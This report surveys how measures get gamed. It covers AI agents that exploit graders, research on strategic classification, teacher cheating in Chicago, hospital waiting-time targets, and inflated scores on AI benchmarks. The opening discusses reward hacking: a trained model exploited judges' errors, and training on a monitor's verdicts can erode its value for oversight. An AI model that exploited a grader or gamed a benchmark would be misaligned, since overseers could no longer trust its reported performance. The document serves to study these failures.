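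Defenders answer that an agent with its own aims tries to avoid mistakes about them, whereas an agent that maximises a grade looks for the grader's mistakes. They also expect slightly wrong values to lead to fairly good results, while a single badly overrated plan is enough to mislead an agent that considers every plan. The critics doubt this difference. They argue that an agent that pursues a slightly wrong value hard enough can also do great harm. They think which approach is safer depends on how large the errors are in each case, which neither side has measured.

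Another reply is that the argument applies mainly to a simple, fixed grader and an enormous search. Developers can update a grader when they find errors, make it mark down plans that look suspicious, and limit how many plans the agent considers. The grader then only has to be reliable on plans the agent can find, a much weaker requirement than the second premise suggests.

The argument holds for an agent that fits its premises, and it gives a good reason not to run a powerful search against a fixed grader. It does not establish that instilling values directly is safer. The programming experiment also suggests that exploitation doesn't require an agent that aims for high grades. The model was small and answered without written reasoning, yet training still led it to exploit the judges' errors. The agent's goals probably matter more after training. A model that has only learned certain exploits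 will tend to repeat them, while one that aims for high grades has a reason to look for new errors in each new grader.

### When to train on the verdict anyway

Keeping a classifier only for checking means leaving known faults in place. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* describes a case in which an AI system misbehaves 5% of the time according to a monitor. If the monitor is right and the system answers a million requests a day, a developer who doesn't train on its verdicts accepts about 50,000 bad answers a day to keep the monitor for checking.

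The case for training is strongest when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on examples of a particular phrasing that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, because the examples cover most of what needs fixing. They object to training directly on the blackmail dilemmas because they see the behaviour there as a symptom of a much broader problem.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* lists training against detectors as a possible benefit of being able to detect misalignment, and adds that a more robust detector would be more useful for this.

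The timing of training on a test may also matter. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests that a weak model early in training may be unable to pass a test without having the quality being tested, while a more capable model could fake it. If a model's values also tend to persist once formed, training on the test early could produce more aligned models, even if the test is worthless by the end of training. This hypothesis has no experimental support so far, and a developer who relied on it would need a different test for the finished model.

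The same essay recommends using good tests on trial models that nobody intends to release, to learn which training methods work. For example, a developer could train small models with five methods, compare them on a reserved test, and use the best method for the full-sized model. The test then influences one choice among five, instead of 100,000 updates to the model's parameters, so it keeps most of its value for checking the final result. The main risk is that a method that works on small models may fail on large ones.

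## Scoring people who can change what is measured

The grade-seeking agents in the previous section were partly hypothetical, but people who know how they will be scored change their behaviour all the time. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so a school might use it to choose pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy many that nobody reads. This would be the adversarial mechanism from the first section, in which people with other aims respond to the score.

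### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. The scorer first publishes a rule, f, which equals 1 for people it accepts and 0 for people it rejects. Each person then keeps their features x or changes them to some x′ at a cost of c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth 1, they choose the x′ with the highest value of

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

People whom the rule would otherwise reject therefore change their features if a change that gets them accepted costs less than 1. The scorer wants to accept those who were qualified before anyone changed their features. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the scorer commits to a rule first, people respond in their own best interest, and no other rule would be more accurate once people had responded to it.

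Suppose exam scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and people are qualified if they would score at least 60 without gaming. A place is worth 1 to each person, and each extra mark takes effort worth c = 0.1, so people will add up to 1/c = 10 marks to get in. If the pass mark is 60, everyone above 50 gets in. Raising it by 1/c, to 70, makes the results accurate again, because only qualified people will make the effort to reach 70. But qualified people between 60 and 70 must now add marks they should not need. Someone at 61 has to add 9 marks, which takes effort worth 0.9.

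| Pass mark | Who gets in | Unqualified people accepted, as a share of everyone | Average cost to a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 50 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | Above 55 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 70 | Above 60 | 0% | 0.125 |

At all three pass marks, a tenth of the people game the exam and spend 0.5 each on average. Raising the mark only shifts this spending from unqualified people to qualified ones.

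Hardt and colleagues prove that, with many features, even approximating the best rule well is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. They give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where roughly every set of features is assigned a number and the cost of a change is the increase in that number. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that, under this assumption, a change in at least one direction between any two sets of features must be free. That is reasonable for how many books someone owns, since people can throw books away, but not for where they live, since moving costs money in both directions.

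Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on real data on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a modelled cost of gaming. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

### Who bears the cost

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the cost in the table's last column the social burden. It is the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they choose to. The paper assumes that people can worsen their features at no cost, and that improving them costs more the further they go. It proves that any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the one a scorer would choose if nobody gamed also imposes a higher burden. As the pass mark rises, accuracy reaches a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls.

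A scorer should therefore not go past the peak, but may have good reason to stop before it. In the exam example, raising the pass mark from 60 to 65 removes half the errors and imposes only a quarter of the burden that raising it to 70 would. For an organisation that distributes aid after a disaster, Milli and colleagues recommend a rule of intermediate strictness, because gaming wastes limited funds but a very strict rule would be hard on the victims least able to prove their need.

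The burden is heavier for groups with higher costs. Suppose a second group has the same exam scores but each extra mark costs its members 0.2, perhaps because they have less access to tutors. With a pass mark of 70, the group's burden is 0.25 instead of 0.125. The eighth of its qualified members who score between 60 and 65 do not apply, because reaching 70 would cost them more than the place is worth. Milli and colleagues prove that if one group's costs are κ times another's, the difference in burden is κ − 1 times the lower-cost group's burden, so any increase in that burden widens the gap.

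Braverman and Garg's *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only what qualified people actually spend. The second group seems better off by that measure only because many of its members gave up, which lowered its average cost to 0.06, against 0.125 for the first group. Milli and colleagues' measure detects this kind of exclusion better.

A stricter rule can also widen the gap in burden between groups when costs are equal, if qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The study assumed a fixed cost for each point gained, and under that assumption the gap in burden grew as the lending threshold rose. It didn't measure how much borrowers actually spend on raising their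 scores.

### Rewarding effort that helps

Pupils can raise their marks by learning the subject, which is usually what the school wants, but this report has so far counted every change as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study which kinds of effort a scoring rule can encourage. In their model, as in economists' multitask model of pay, people divide their effort among several activities, and the scorer sees only the results.

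Their main example is a teacher who grades pupils on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 marks to the homework. If the two count equally, an hour of study adds 2 marks to the final grade because it raises both, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade.

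If an hour of study added only 1 mark to each, no weights would encourage pupils to study. They could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and use the other 20 minutes to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no mix of other activities gives results at least as good for less effort, some weighted sum of the results makes the desired activity a best choice. More complicated rules that never penalise better results can encourage only what a weighted sum can.

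A scorer should therefore look for several measures that the desired effort improves together. For example, a restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to visit, but better food brings both good reviews and more visitors, so a review website could rank restaurants on a weighted combination of the two. To choose the weights, however, the scorer must know how each kind of effort affects each measure.

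### Why improvement depends on causes

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as the average rise in the goal that results from people's responses to a rule:

improvement = average goal after people respond − average goal before.

Under one definition, a scoring rule encourages gaming if the people it scores do not improve on average. Because the definition concerns averages, some people may still game a rule that counts as encouraging improvement.

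In their example, a company filters applicants for programming jobs partly by how much they have contributed to open-source software. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers. But if good programmers simply contribute more, applicants who contribute just to pass the filter gain no skill. Past data can show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases, so the company can't tell from that alone which incentive it is creating.

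Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose a procedure could always find such a rule or correctly report that none exists. One could then test which of two related variables causes the other by treating the second as the goal and letting people change only the first, without effort. The procedure would find a rule if the first causes the second, and report that none exists if the second causes the first. Repeating this for every related pair would show the direction of causation in each. The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change in the first can raise the second.

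A scorer can still design good incentives, because it can learn about causes from experiments. For example, the company could pay a random half of a group of programmers to contribute to open-source projects and later compare the two halves' skills.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) argues that scoring people only on features that cause the goal can keep predictions accurate after people respond to the scoring, and can also align their interests with the scorer's. Features that are only effects of the goal can also encourage improvement. For example, a higher interview score does not make anyone a better programmer, but if learning to program is the easiest way to raise the score, using it encourages people to learn. In a formal example from Miller and colleagues, whether people improve depends on which changes are easiest to make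 together.

### How much weight to give a score people can change

When all the effort is gaming, the scorer can still decide how much to rely on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a scorer who estimates each person's quality, G, from a score, M. The more weight b the scorer puts on M, the more people inflate it:

M = G + b × γ,

where γ is a person's gaming ability. The discrepancy ξ is therefore b × γ, and its size depends on the scorer's own rule. Suppose G and γ are independent and each has a variance of 1. The scorer's estimate is b × M plus a constant that corrects for average inflation, which gives an average squared error of

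(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real differences in quality too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

| How the scorer chooses the weight | Weight b | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use data from before people gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep refitting until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Minimise the error, allowing for gaming | 0.59 | 0.289 |

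Before anyone games, M equals G, so fitting to past data gives a weight of 1. Once people respond to that weight, using the score is no better than ignoring it. If the scorer keeps collecting new data and refitting, the weight settles at 0.68. This weight is the best fit to the data it produces, so reducing it slightly barely worsens the estimates for that data. The reduction also discourages gaming, which makes the data more informative, and this gain is larger than the loss from the worse fit.

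The scorer has to keep the weight at 0.59 even though the data collected under that weight suggest 0.74, because raising it would lead people to game more. Competition makes this harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data will lose to one that doesn't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this could justify government intervention.

The result depends on people differing in how much they game. If everyone added the same amount, the scorer could subtract it. If gaming is slight and mostly done by weaker candidates, it narrows the spread of scores, and the best weight can be higher than the weight fitted to past data. Even then, the best weight is lower than any positive weight at which refitting would settle.

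### Gaming when everyone has the same costs

Charles Goodhart returned to the law named after him in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper covers regressions, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of features. Statisticians often add a penalty for large weights to keep a regression from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Ridge regression, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights.

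Hennessy and Goodhart show that the penalty also reduces gaming. Suppose changing any feature by an amount a costs ½ × c × a². People then change each feature by its weight divided by c, which raises everyone's prediction by the sum of the squared weights divided by c. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and c = 2, every prediction is 0.5 too high.

Because everyone games by the same amount in this model, the statistician can subtract 0.5 from each prediction and keep the weights unchanged. If the cost depends on the percentage change, people with higher true values add more, so the statistician must shrink the weights. For example, a weight of 1 falls to about 0.73 when c = 2. For more complicated cases, Hennessy and Goodhart suggest calculating how the people in the training data would have gamed each candidate rule, then choosing the rule that predicts best from those altered features.

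These corrections make the predictions accurate, but people still waste effort on gaming. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, each person spends 0.25 on gaming and gains nothing, because the statistician has already allowed for it. Anyone who stopped would get a lower prediction than they deserve, so one person's gaming leaves others little choice but to game too. A statistician interested only in accuracy ignores this wasted effort and so chooses a smaller penalty than would be best for society.

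Averaging the predictions of several models can also reduce the harm from gaming. Averaging two models halves it if they use entirely different features and the squared weights in each add up to the same total.

### Retraining and stable rules

Scorers often respond to gaming by retraining on new data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study when retraining works, including cases where nobody is gaming. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative because acting on them changes the outcome.

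Let D(θ) be the distribution of people and outcomes that appears after the scorer uses a model with parameters θ. The scorer would like to minimise the *performative risk*, which is the model's average error on D(θ), its own distribution. Retraining does something different. It takes the data produced by the current model and finds the model with the lowest error on them:

θ_new = the θ that minimises the average error on D(θ_current).

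A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. Frankel and Kartik's weight of 0.68 is an example.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the example also works with loans. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are high-risk and half are low-risk. Before the bank acts on any predictions, 70% of the high-risk borrowers and 30% of the low-risk borrowers default. For each percentage point that a predicted default rate is above or below 50%, the actual rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point.

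| | Predicted default rate, high-risk group | Actual default rate, high-risk group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest performative risk | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and soon to 75%, where it matches the actual probability. But the bank can reduce its average error further by making its predictions more extreme, because this pushes outcomes closer to certainty, and nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. The model with the lowest error also causes more high-risk borrowers to default, so accuracy is a poor proxy for what borrowers need, even when the bank accounts for the effects of its predictions.

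Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl) and small changes in the model have a small enough effect on the population. If any of these three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, stable models are close to the ones with the lowest performative risk. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, points out that this theory makes assumptions about how smoothly people respond, instead of modelling what they want.

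In the exam example, many pass marks are stable. If the mark is 60, everyone who games the exam scores exactly 60 and none of them is qualified, so retraining raises the mark slightly. This continues until the mark reaches 65, where half of those who score exactly 65 are qualified and rejecting them all no longer improves accuracy. A mark of 65 still lets in 5% who are unqualified, while a mark of 70 is also stable and lets in none. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that the stable marks form a range, with the most accurate at the top. They see an advantage in lower marks, which impose less of a burden.

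### Learning when costs are unknown

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) notes that most of this research assumes the scorer knows exactly how people will respond to any rule. If the examiner in the example sets a pass mark of 70 but people add only 5 marks, the rule wrongly rejects the 5% of people between 60 and 65. If they add 15, it wrongly accepts the 5% between 55 and 60.

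Someone who scores many people in turn can learn from their responses. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017), the scorer sees only each person's altered features and, afterwards, whether they were qualified. The scorer doesn't see the original features or the effort needed to change them, both of which may differ from person to person. The paper gives an algorithm whose average error approaches that of the best single rule when effort is measured by, for example, the squared distance between old and new features.

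Their comparison accounts for how people would have responded to a different rule. Without this, recorded data can be misleading. Under a pass mark of 70, nobody in the exam example scores between 60 and 70, because everyone who would have done so has raised their score to 70. Judged on these records, a pass mark of 60 would appear to make no errors, but in practice it would let in everyone between 50 and 60, who would raise their scores to 60.

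Dong and colleagues also assume that only unqualified people game the classifier. Without this assumption, the most accurate spam filter might be one that honest senders can pass only by disguising their emails too.

### Rules that involve chance

Braverman and Garg argue that rules with some randomness can be more accurate and reduce the cost of gaming. Suppose the chance of acceptance in the exam example rises steadily from 0 at a score of 55 to 1 at 65. An extra mark adds at most 0.1 to the chance of acceptance and costs 0.1, so nobody gains by gaming. The rule wrongly accepts 1.25% of people and wrongly rejects another 1.25%. A fixed pass mark of 67.5 would have the same total error, but would cost qualified people an average of 0.07 each in gaming.

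However, qualified people who score between 60 and 65 may now be rejected by chance. The rule also fails if people can reapply for free, since almost everyone above 55 would eventually get in.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies scorers who use random rules and learn as people arrive. In its model, each person can switch only to certain other sets of features. The model counts only wrong decisions as losses, so a qualified person who games the rule and is accepted adds no loss. It therefore leaves out the burden that Milli and colleagues measure.

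### Does secrecy help?

If nobody knew the rule in the exam example, a pass mark of 60 would be perfectly accurate and impose no burden. But Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, because rules leak and people can work them out from past decisions. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who shared ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations in private chat groups. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* describes the usual result as people knowing part of the rule and acting on that. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders over outsiders.

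A partial leak can be worse for accuracy than either full secrecy or full publicity. Suppose half of the applicants know the rule and the other half just take the exam. A pass mark of 60 admits informed people between 50 and 60, who are 5% of all applicants. A pass mark of 70 rejects uninformed people between 60 and 70, also 5% of applicants, and any mark in between gives the same total error. If everyone knew the rule, a pass mark of 70 would make no errors, but qualified people between 60 and 70 would have to inflate their scores to pass. Secrecy also prevents people from responding to the rule by improving in the ways the scorer wants.

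*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that tested how people respond to scoring in practice. The researchers gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that imitated "digital credit" apps, which judge borrowers by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital credit loan at the time. Participants earned money if the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers estimated how hard it was to change different kinds of phone use, and used these estimates to design scoring rules that took gaming into account.

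According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021), participants who saw the rule's exact weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Those who knew less about the rule responded even more erratically, and often in the wrong direction. Secrecy thus made gaming less effective but added noise to the data. The app's users were far from the perfectly informed people assumed in the standard model.

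Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that stable rules may disappear if even a few people depart from the model. Suppose a tenth of the exam candidates never game. If the pass mark is 65, the only people who score between 60 and 65 are non-gamers, all of them qualified, so retraining lowers the mark to 60. Gamers from below 60 then move up to exactly 60. Retraining raises the mark step by step until it is close to 65, then lowers it again, so no pass mark is stable.

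A pass mark of 70 is perfectly accurate when everyone games, but when some candidates don't, it rejects the qualified ones among them who score between 60 and 70. An examiner who suspects that many candidates will not game should choose a lower mark, and check it by finding out how qualified some of the rejected candidates are.

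## Performance targets in schools, hospitals and AI benchmarks

A teacher or hospital manager has many duties, unlike the exam candidates in the previous section, who had only a score to think about. A target for one duty can draw time away from the others. Economists first studied this problem as a question about pay.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

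Suppose a teacher prepares lessons for 10 hours a week, spending *a* hours on basic skills, which the test covers, and *b* hours on creative thinking, which it doesn't. The value to pupils is √(*ab*), so neither kind of teaching is worth anything without the other. An even split gives √(5 × 5) = 5. The school then adds a bonus for test results. The teacher would work 10 hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how she divides them, so even a tiny bonus moves all 10 hours to basic skills, and the value falls to √(10 × 0) = 0. A larger bonus might persuade her to work 14 hours, but the value would still be 0.

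A teacher on a flat wage has no reason to refuse the even split the school asks for. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage is best whenever the work is worthless without the unmeasured task and people will do some work without a bonus. This holds even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. The theorem resembles the earlier result that optimisation drives unseen features to their minimum, but here the employer can avoid the harm by not rewarding the proxy.

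A bonus can be better than a flat wage if something else protects the unmeasured task. Suppose school inspectors ensure that creative thinking always gets the equivalent of s extra hours, so the value is √(a × (b + s)). The table compares a flat wage, under which the teacher divides 10 hours in the best way, with a bonus that leads her to spend 14 hours on basic skills alone.

| Hours guaranteed by inspection (s) | Value with a flat wage | Value with a bonus |
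|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 9.2 |

The bonus is the better choice once the guarantee exceeds about 3 hours, before counting the cost of inspections and extra work. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully. Contracts for commercial buildings commonly reward finishing on time, while contracts for home improvements rarely do, perhaps because commercial buyers are better at specifying and checking quality. Another possible reason, which Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge, is that homeowners often change the design halfway through.

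In less extreme cases, a small bonus may be best. If the measure is accurate, the right bonus for an extra hour on the measured task is

value of that hour − value of the time it takes from the unmeasured task.

If an hour on basic skills is worth £10 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth £16 an hour, the best bonus is £10 − £8 = £2. If the other teaching is worth £30 an hour, the formula gives £10 − £15 = −£5. A teacher could easily lower her pupils' marks to collect a negative bonus, so the school should pay no bonus. But if work on basic skills makes the other teaching easier, the second term changes sign and the bonus should be higher than £10.

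### Why correlation is a poor guide to a measure's worth

Most real measures respond to several tasks at once. The economist George Baker worked out what such a measure is worth, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, explains the result with two tasks. If a worker puts efforts a₁ and a₂ into them, then

G = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + noise,

M = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise.

The employer pays a bonus of b for each point of M, and the efforts cost the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂². The worker raises each effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which gives a₁ = b × g₁ and a₂ = b × g₂. The best bonus is

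b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²).

With this bonus, the value of the work minus the cost of the effort is cos²θ times its maximum, where θ is the angle between the directions (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂). It is half the maximum when the measure is at 45° to the goal, and zero at 90°.

This result does not depend on the noise, although the noise can determine the correlation between M and G. Suppose a company has many identical managers in different markets, and the goal is a₁ + a₂ plus the effect of the business cycle.

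| Measure | Correlation with the goal before any bonus | Angle | Share of possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ plus the same business-cycle effect | 1 | 45° | 50% |
| a₁ + a₂ plus unrelated noise | 0 | 0° | 100% |

Before the bonus, the managers all behave alike, so their results differ only because of noise. The first measure tracks the goal perfectly until the company pays for it. Managers then work on a₁ alone. Gibbons's example is a division's earnings and the firm's share price, which rise and fall together with the economy, although only the share price reflects work whose benefits come years later. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from correlation doesn't help here, because it applies only to behaviour close to the behaviour that produced the correlation, and a bonus is meant to change behaviour.

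Noise in a measure still matters when workers dislike uncertain pay, because the employer must compensate them for the risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) therefore describes a measure by both its distortion and its risk.

In these models, each point earns the same amount, whereas many real schemes reward reaching a threshold. At the food company Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. According to Gibbons, they delivered steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the firm. The schemes in Chicago's schools and England's hospitals also used thresholds.

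### Teachers who changed answers in Chicago

From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum in reading or maths. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for teachers and administrators who had responded by cheating, for instance by altering answer sheets. They had every test answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000, covering over 40,000 classroom-years.

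They used two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, the next year. The other was a suspicious answer pattern, such as identical blocks of answers or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In one class, more than half of the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test.

Either sign can occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many more classes showed both than chance would explain. Suppose 5% of honest classes show each sign, and the two are unrelated. Two or three of every 1,000 honest classes would then show both. If 15 classes in a real sample of 1,000 show both, about 12 of them have probably cheated. Using this method, they estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

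The true share was probably higher. When the researchers altered six answers for half of the pupils in a class, the method caught just over half of the crude alterations and about a third of the careful ones. It would have flagged fewer than 3% of classes where good teaching had produced the same gain.

Cheating increased mainly in below-average classes, where the new rules mattered. In a class one standard deviation below the average, probation raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, compared with a usual rate of 1.1%. Classes equally far above the average showed no significant change. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' tests, and so had more opportunity to cheat, were about 50% more likely to do so.

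This was falsification, which the basic multitask model leaves out, although Holmstrom and Milgrom note that one could add manipulation as another activity. But a model in which teachers care only about scores would predict far more cheating than Jacob and Levitt found. They knew of only two cases in which Chicago had punished a teacher for cheating, so fear of punishment can hardly explain why most classes showed no sign of it, and many teachers presumably thought it was wrong.

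Cheating also had little effect on the city's average. Jacob and Levitt calculated that even if each cheating teacher raised scores by two grades, the changes in policy would have inflated average reading levels by only about 0.01 of a grade. Teaching to the test was probably a larger problem. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002), a companion paper, reports that much of the gain under such policies did not carry over to other tests of apparently the same skills.

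### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000, the English government set targets for how long patients could wait for planned hospital treatment. The maximum was 18 months in March 2001 and fell in steps to 6 months in December 2005. The government published each hospital's results and could dismiss the managers of poorly performing hospitals, a policy that critics called "targets and terror". Scotland, whose health service was similar, kept a 12-month maximum until 2003 and did not enforce it this way.

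Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, estimated the effect by subtracting the change in Scotland from the change in England. The average wait fell by 13 days, and the longest waits fell by much more. A seminar paper from the Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2016) estimates that the share of patients waiting over six months fell by 6 to 7 percentage points. Propper (2008) found that the size of the estimates differed between published and unpublished data, but that long waits fell relative to Scotland in both.

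Propper and colleagues found no sign that other care suffered, although the multitask model suggests it should have. Hospitals treated more planned patients without reducing emergency care, and some measures of quality improved. Hospitals also did not appear to treat patients out of order to meet the target, for instance by putting a patient who had waited 17 months with a minor complaint ahead of one in urgent need.

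Propper and colleagues suggest that targets can work where people widely agree that performance must improve, because staff may then see the target as a shared mission. In the model's terms, hospitals may have increased their total effort, or found spare capacity, instead of moving effort between tasks. Doctors' concern for their patients may also have protected the care that the target left out, much as inspections did in the teaching example.

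The target counted only patients on an "active" list, and the study found that hospitals gamed it by taking some patients off the list, temporarily or permanently. The researchers concluded from their measures of quality that this did not harm patients' health.

The clock also started only when a patient joined the list after seeing a specialist. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study of 2006 to 2009 by Marques and colleagues, which found that official waits fell sharply while total waits did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before joining the list. A comparison of official waits would miss this, so part of the 13-day reduction could be time that hospitals moved to an earlier stage. However, Marques and colleagues studied a later period, and the quoted passage mentions no comparison with a country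 without the targets. Such a shift also would not explain why hospitals treated more patients or why some measures of quality improved.

### A university's place in the rankings

University rankings combine many measures, which should make it harder to rise by neglecting one of them. But universities often supply the figures themselves. In 2021, Columbia University shared second place in the *U.S. News & World Report* national ranking, partly because it had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students.

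Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked this against the university's public class directory. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), he estimated that the true share was between 63% and 67%. Columbia later revised the figure to 57% and said it had previously used outdated or incorrect methods. It placed 18th in the next ranking.

Whether or not anyone intended it, the false figure raised the score although no class became smaller. In the multitask model, measurement errors are noise, as likely to lower a score as to raise it. But an institution that reports on itself has more reason to find and correct errors that lower its score than errors that raise it.

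### Scores on AI benchmarks

AI developers compete for places on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

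Picking the version with the highest rating tends to overstate its quality, an effect called the optimiser's curse. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A company that entered only one equally good version would not get this advantage. The multitask model does not cover this effect, because the score rises without any change in anyone's effort. The remedy is to publish every result, or to rate the chosen version again on new votes.

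A company can also enter a model that differs from the one people will use. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on the leaderboard. When the leaderboard added the version Meta had released to the public, that version ranked around 30th.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and a solution counts if the program then passes a set of tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

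These two faults are worse together than alone. Suppose the tests for 10 out of 100 problems reject correct solutions unless they match details of the original fix. A model that solves every problem from scratch then scores 90, while one that remembers the original fixes can score 100. The difference between scores of 30 and 50 would still mostly reflect skill, but a score above 90 would mostly reflect memory. The benchmark therefore becomes less informative as models improve, even if no developer tries to game it. Human programmers had checked the problems before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, so an initial check doesn't remove the need for another when scores approach the maximum.

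### Audits and repeat tests

Chicago provides unusually direct evidence on audits. In spring 2002, the school system asked Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes to retest. Specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original test. The table shows the reading results, on a scale where pupils typically gain about 15 points a year.

| Classes | Gain over the year on the first test | Change on the retest |
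|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | Almost twice the city average of 14.3 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gain without suspicious answers | 20.6 | Slight rise |
| Chosen at random | About average | −2.3 (reading and maths combined) |

The first group's apparent success disappeared in the retest, while the third group's was confirmed. An audit based only on large gains would have unfairly cast suspicion on the best teachers. Without the last two groups, the suspected teachers could have argued that pupils tried less hard the second time. The results led to investigations of 29 classrooms.

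Random checks alone would have caught few of the cheats. With about 100 retests a year across roughly 5,000 classrooms, each class would have a 1 in 50 chance of being retested. To deter a teacher who weighs only the gain from cheating against the expected penalty, the penalty would have to be 50 times the gain. If better targeting raised a cheat's chance of a retest to 1 in 3, a penalty of three times the gain would be enough. A few random checks are still worth keeping, because they show what honest classes' results look like and can reveal kinds of cheating that the detection method misses.

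There is less evidence that audits deter cheating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt found no significant relationship between the city's audits and cheating, although their records of the audits were incomplete. Preventing cheating may be more reliable than punishing it. Jacob and Levitt recommend that outsiders supervise the tests, which fits their finding about teachers who tested their own pupils.

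### Delayed, varied and subjective measures

Rewarding teachers for results that last would also make cheating less worthwhile. Among the tenth of classes with the largest gains in reading, those whose answers looked normal still had 81% of their extra gain a year later, while those with the most suspicious answers had kept less than 13%. (The working paper describes the second figure as the share lost, but its argument only makes sense if this is the share kept.) However, a delayed score also depends on the next teacher, and a school may need to act on a bad result before that score is available.

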